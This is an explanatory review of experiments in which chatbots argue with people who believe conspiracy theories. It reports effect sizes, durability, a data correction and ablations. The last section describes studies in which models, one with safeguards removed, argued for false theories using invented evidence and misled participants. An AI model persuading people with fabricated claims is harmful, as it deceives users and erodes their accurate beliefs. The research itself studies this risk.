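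Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change conspiracy believers' minds had answered the wrong arguments. Two people may both think that the American government planned the 9/11 attacks but have different reasons, and a general rebuttal may address neither person's. Few human debaters know enough to answer whatever a believer brings up, but a large language model might, because it learns from an enormous body of text.

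### Eight minutes of argument

Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. A chatbot summed up the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered 50 or more. Some of them then had a conversation in which the chatbot, given their reasons and rating, argued against the theory. The control group talked to the same chatbot about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. After three rounds, which took about eight minutes, everyone rated the theory again.

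| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief, compared with the control group | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |
| Fall as a share of starting belief | 21% | 19% |
| The same, control group | 1% | 3% |

In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who argued with the model ended up rating their belief below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers had picked people with high ratings, so some of the drop could have been regression to the mean, but the comparison with the control group accounts for this.

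The researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. Even if everyone who didn't reply had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The conversations also affected theories that nobody had discussed. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 other popular conspiracy theories before and after. Ratings of the theories a person had believed at the start fell by 9.4 points after an argument with the model and by 3.3 points in the control group. The difference between the groups was still 5.3 points two months later.

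Some of the article's numbers turned out to be wrong, and *Science*, which published it, warned readers while it checked the data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers corrected their archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the researchers report that the other results kept their direction, significance and approximate size. The figures above are the original ones. Brendan Nyhan, co-author of the 2010 backfire paper, told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students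 had reproduced the results in two experiments.

### What changed people's minds

Besides offering evidence, a chatbot is polite and patient, and people may trust a machine to be neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) randomly assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions of the conversation, changing one feature at a time to see which mattered.

| What the researchers changed | People | Fall in belief |
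|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard conversation) | 333 | 10.9 points |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to inform and not to persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| Left people's own evidence out of the statement they rated | 164 | 13.3 |
| Took the first rating before people set out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
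| Told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. The AI still said the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking believers to think of the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. A typical claim was that the flag on the Moon seemed to fly because it had a rod along its top edge. An earlier draft, *Just the facts*, had 1,297 participants and described this version's effect as null. A fall of 3.8 points is more than no effect, but some of it is probably regression to the mean.

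The experiment could not detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so some of the other features may matter a little. The no-facts version removed sources, precision and reasoning together, so the result does not show which of them people need. The amount of evidence seems less important, since replies half as long worked at least as well.

In a second experiment with 903 people, the model reduced belief even without a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation, by 11.8 after a single message that answered the person's reasons, and by 1.4 in a control group. The single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a range from 58% to 101%.

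This is a large effect for such a short exchange, but it is modest by the standard of Bayes' rule. In the second experiment, believers' average rating fell from 80.5% to 65.9%. If we read the ratings as probabilities, believers treated the conversation as roughly 2-to-1 evidence against their theory, about the weight that participants in the political studies by Bowes and colleagues gave to a single sentence naming a university. A believer who started at 80% and accepted the counterevidence as 10 to 1 would have ended at 29%. Individual results varied widely, however, and 23% of those who started above the midpoint finished below it.

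Arguing with a chatbot can weaken people's conspiracy beliefs even when they think they are talking to a human. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people with conspiracy beliefs or other unfounded beliefs argue with a model, which the researchers described to some as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. Confidence in the beliefs fell by similar amounts in both groups. Working in the Netherlands and Germany, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) went further in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluding that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite people's perception of them as AI.

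### A list of facts or an answer to the person's reasons

If believers need answers to their own reasons, a general fact sheet should persuade them much less than a chatbot that addresses those reasons. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran the comparison in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They recruited 472 Americans who suspected a plot in the first case and 1,042 in the second. Some argued with a chatbot, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked to a chatbot about something else.

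Arguing with the model lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump study and 7.5 in the Kirk study, compared with the unrelated conversation. Compared with the fact list, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list alone lowered belief by only about one point. However, the model had instructions to persuade and the list contained no arguments, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of answering each person's reasons.

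The effects were roughly half as large as those for older theories. That makes sense if believers respond to the strength of the evidence, because little was known at the time. In the Trump study, the model had fewer facts to offer and spent more time urging caution. Talking to it did not increase people's trust in the official explanation, perhaps because officials had explained so little.

The evidence on later events is mixed. A gunman made a second attempt on Trump's life two months after the first. People who had argued with the model about the first attempt had about half the odds, compared with others, of thinking that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. But people who had argued about Kirk's death were no less suspicious than others about a mass shooting at a Michigan church soon afterwards, though they scored about three points lower on general conspiracy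 beliefs.

### Beliefs bound up with prejudice and party

Conspiracy theories about Jews matter more to believers' identity than many others, such as those about the Moon landing, because they are centuries old and closely linked to prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six such theories. Their reasons varied widely. Among the claims people made in support of the Great Replacement theory, which accuses elites of deliberately replacing white populations, 60% came from only one participant each, so a prepared rebuttal would have missed most of them.

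Belief fell by 13.1 points more among people who argued with a chatbot than in a control group, a drop similar to that for other theories. A third group only read a notice calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory. The notice made it obvious which answer researchers wanted, so this group tested whether people simply give that answer. The notice lowered belief by about 4 points, and arguing with the chatbot lowered it by 9.3 points more.

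A month later, 896 of the participants answered again. Ratings among those who had argued with the model had started at 82.3, dropped to 67.4 and then risen to 70.3. Because the control group's ratings had also drifted down in the meantime, Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the immediate change survived, less than was reported in 2024. Without adjusting for the control group, the figure would be about 80%.

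The argument worked less well on the quarter of participants who believed antisemitic theories most strongly. It did not improve participants' opinion of Jews on average, but among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable opinion, it raised that opinion by 7.3 points compared with the control group.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. Model-written arguments that answered each person's claim lowered confidence more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong did. Arguments that also appealed to the person's values did no better than arguments that concentrated on information. Confidence fell most among the firmest believers, though they also had the most room to fall.

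All these participants were paid to take a survey and had not sought out an argument. The researchers also opened a public website, and Dollman (2025) examined its visitors in *Debunkbot Analysis*. Of those who finished, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. There was no control group, so we can't tell whether arguing with the chatbot caused the increases in certainty. Visitors were mostly educated Democrats, some were probably joking, and about a third of those who finished had refused to share their data. Dollman notes that the people who refused may be the ones researchers would most like to study.

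### Who revised furthest

Motives made some difference. In the 2024 experiments, people who said their theory was extremely important to their view of the world revised their belief less than others, but it still fell 5.8 points more than that of comparable people in the control group. People who trusted AI and public institutions revised more. In pooled data from three experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with about two more points of revision, but the argument still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people with low trust. Having friends or relatives who shared the theory did not clearly make people revise less.

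Costello and colleagues did not test any measure of reasoning ability in 2024. The closest trait they tested was education, which had no consistent effect. In the 2026 experiment with a single message, better-educated believers revised their beliefs slightly less after the standard conversation, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.056).

About 12 days after the first 2024 experiment, 623 participants filled in a six-statement questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking. Arguing with the model had an effect of about 12 points among people who scored one standard deviation below average and almost 20 points among those one standard deviation above. This result is unusual, because most studies of myside bias had found no advantage for high scorers.

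The link is also fragile. The conventional test gives *p* = 0.009, but in the researchers' Bayesian analysis the data are about equally likely with and without a link. People also answered the questionnaire after the conversation, so changing their minds may have raised their scores, as it may have raised the psychologists' humility scores. However, the treated and control groups had similar average scores, which is evidence against this. If the link is real, a likely reason is that the model supplied the counterarguments, so believers only had to take them seriously, whereas high scorers in the myside studies had to think of arguments against their own views.

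### When the arguments point the wrong way

In all these experiments, the model argued for the accurate side, so anyone who changed their mind almost certainly became more accurate. The experiments therefore can't distinguish people who recognise good evidence from people who go along with whatever they hear. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, separated the two by having models argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them.

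Participants named a theory they were unsure about, so their ratings began near 55. Each was randomly assigned a model that argued either for or against the theory. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false. The first three experiments had 2,724 participants, and a fourth tested newer models on 1,272 more.

| Model | Rise after arguments for the theory | Fall after arguments against it | Advantage for arguments against |
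|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | −1.5 points |
| Ordinary model | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary model, told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Three newer models, averaged | 20.1 | 20.3 | 0.2 |

The first two columns measure readiness to revise, and the last roughly measures how well people tell good arguments from bad. When the chatbot was not instructed to be truthful, participants revised very readily and showed almost no ability to tell good arguments from bad. In the first experiment, they treated the case for a theory as evidence of about 1.8 to 1 in its favour, and the case against it as about 1.6 to 1 against. After a conversation full of invented evidence, one participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour.

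In the first experiment, about a quarter of the claims made in favour of conspiracy theories were false, compared with 12% of those made against. Participants nevertheless rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative, and rated both sides as equally unbiased. They may have enjoyed being told that their suspicions were right.

When the model was told to use only true claims, the accurate side regained an advantage, but the listeners deserve little credit for this. The model had fewer arguments it could use, and in 15% of these conversations it did not argue for the theory at all. One of the newer models usually refused to promote the theories, and belief fell even when that model was told to raise it. Carefully chosen true statements can also mislead. In the first two experiments, belief still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations that had the most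 accurate claims.

It is hard to blame participants for not checking claims about chemistry or old court cases mid-conversation. But Bayes' rule suggests a precaution that requires no knowledge of the subject. If a speaker would argue for a claim whether or not it was true, their ability to make a case for it is no evidence that it is true. The case should count only if it is better than one would expect for a false claim. In the eight-version experiment, though, people who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds changed their beliefs almost as much as those who did not know.

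Participants showed some signs of judgement. Arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for it moved only 7% that far. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level, although the researchers had also told people that the first conversation had misled them. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by no more than 9.

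Costello and colleagues also added up the effects in both directions to see which traits predicted how far people changed their beliefs. Trust in AI was the strongest predictor. People who trusted it more moved further whichever side it argued, so the people who looked most open to evidence in the earlier experiments would also have been the easiest to mislead. Better-educated people moved slightly less overall, so they would have seemed a little more closed-minded than others in an experiment that used only accurate arguments.
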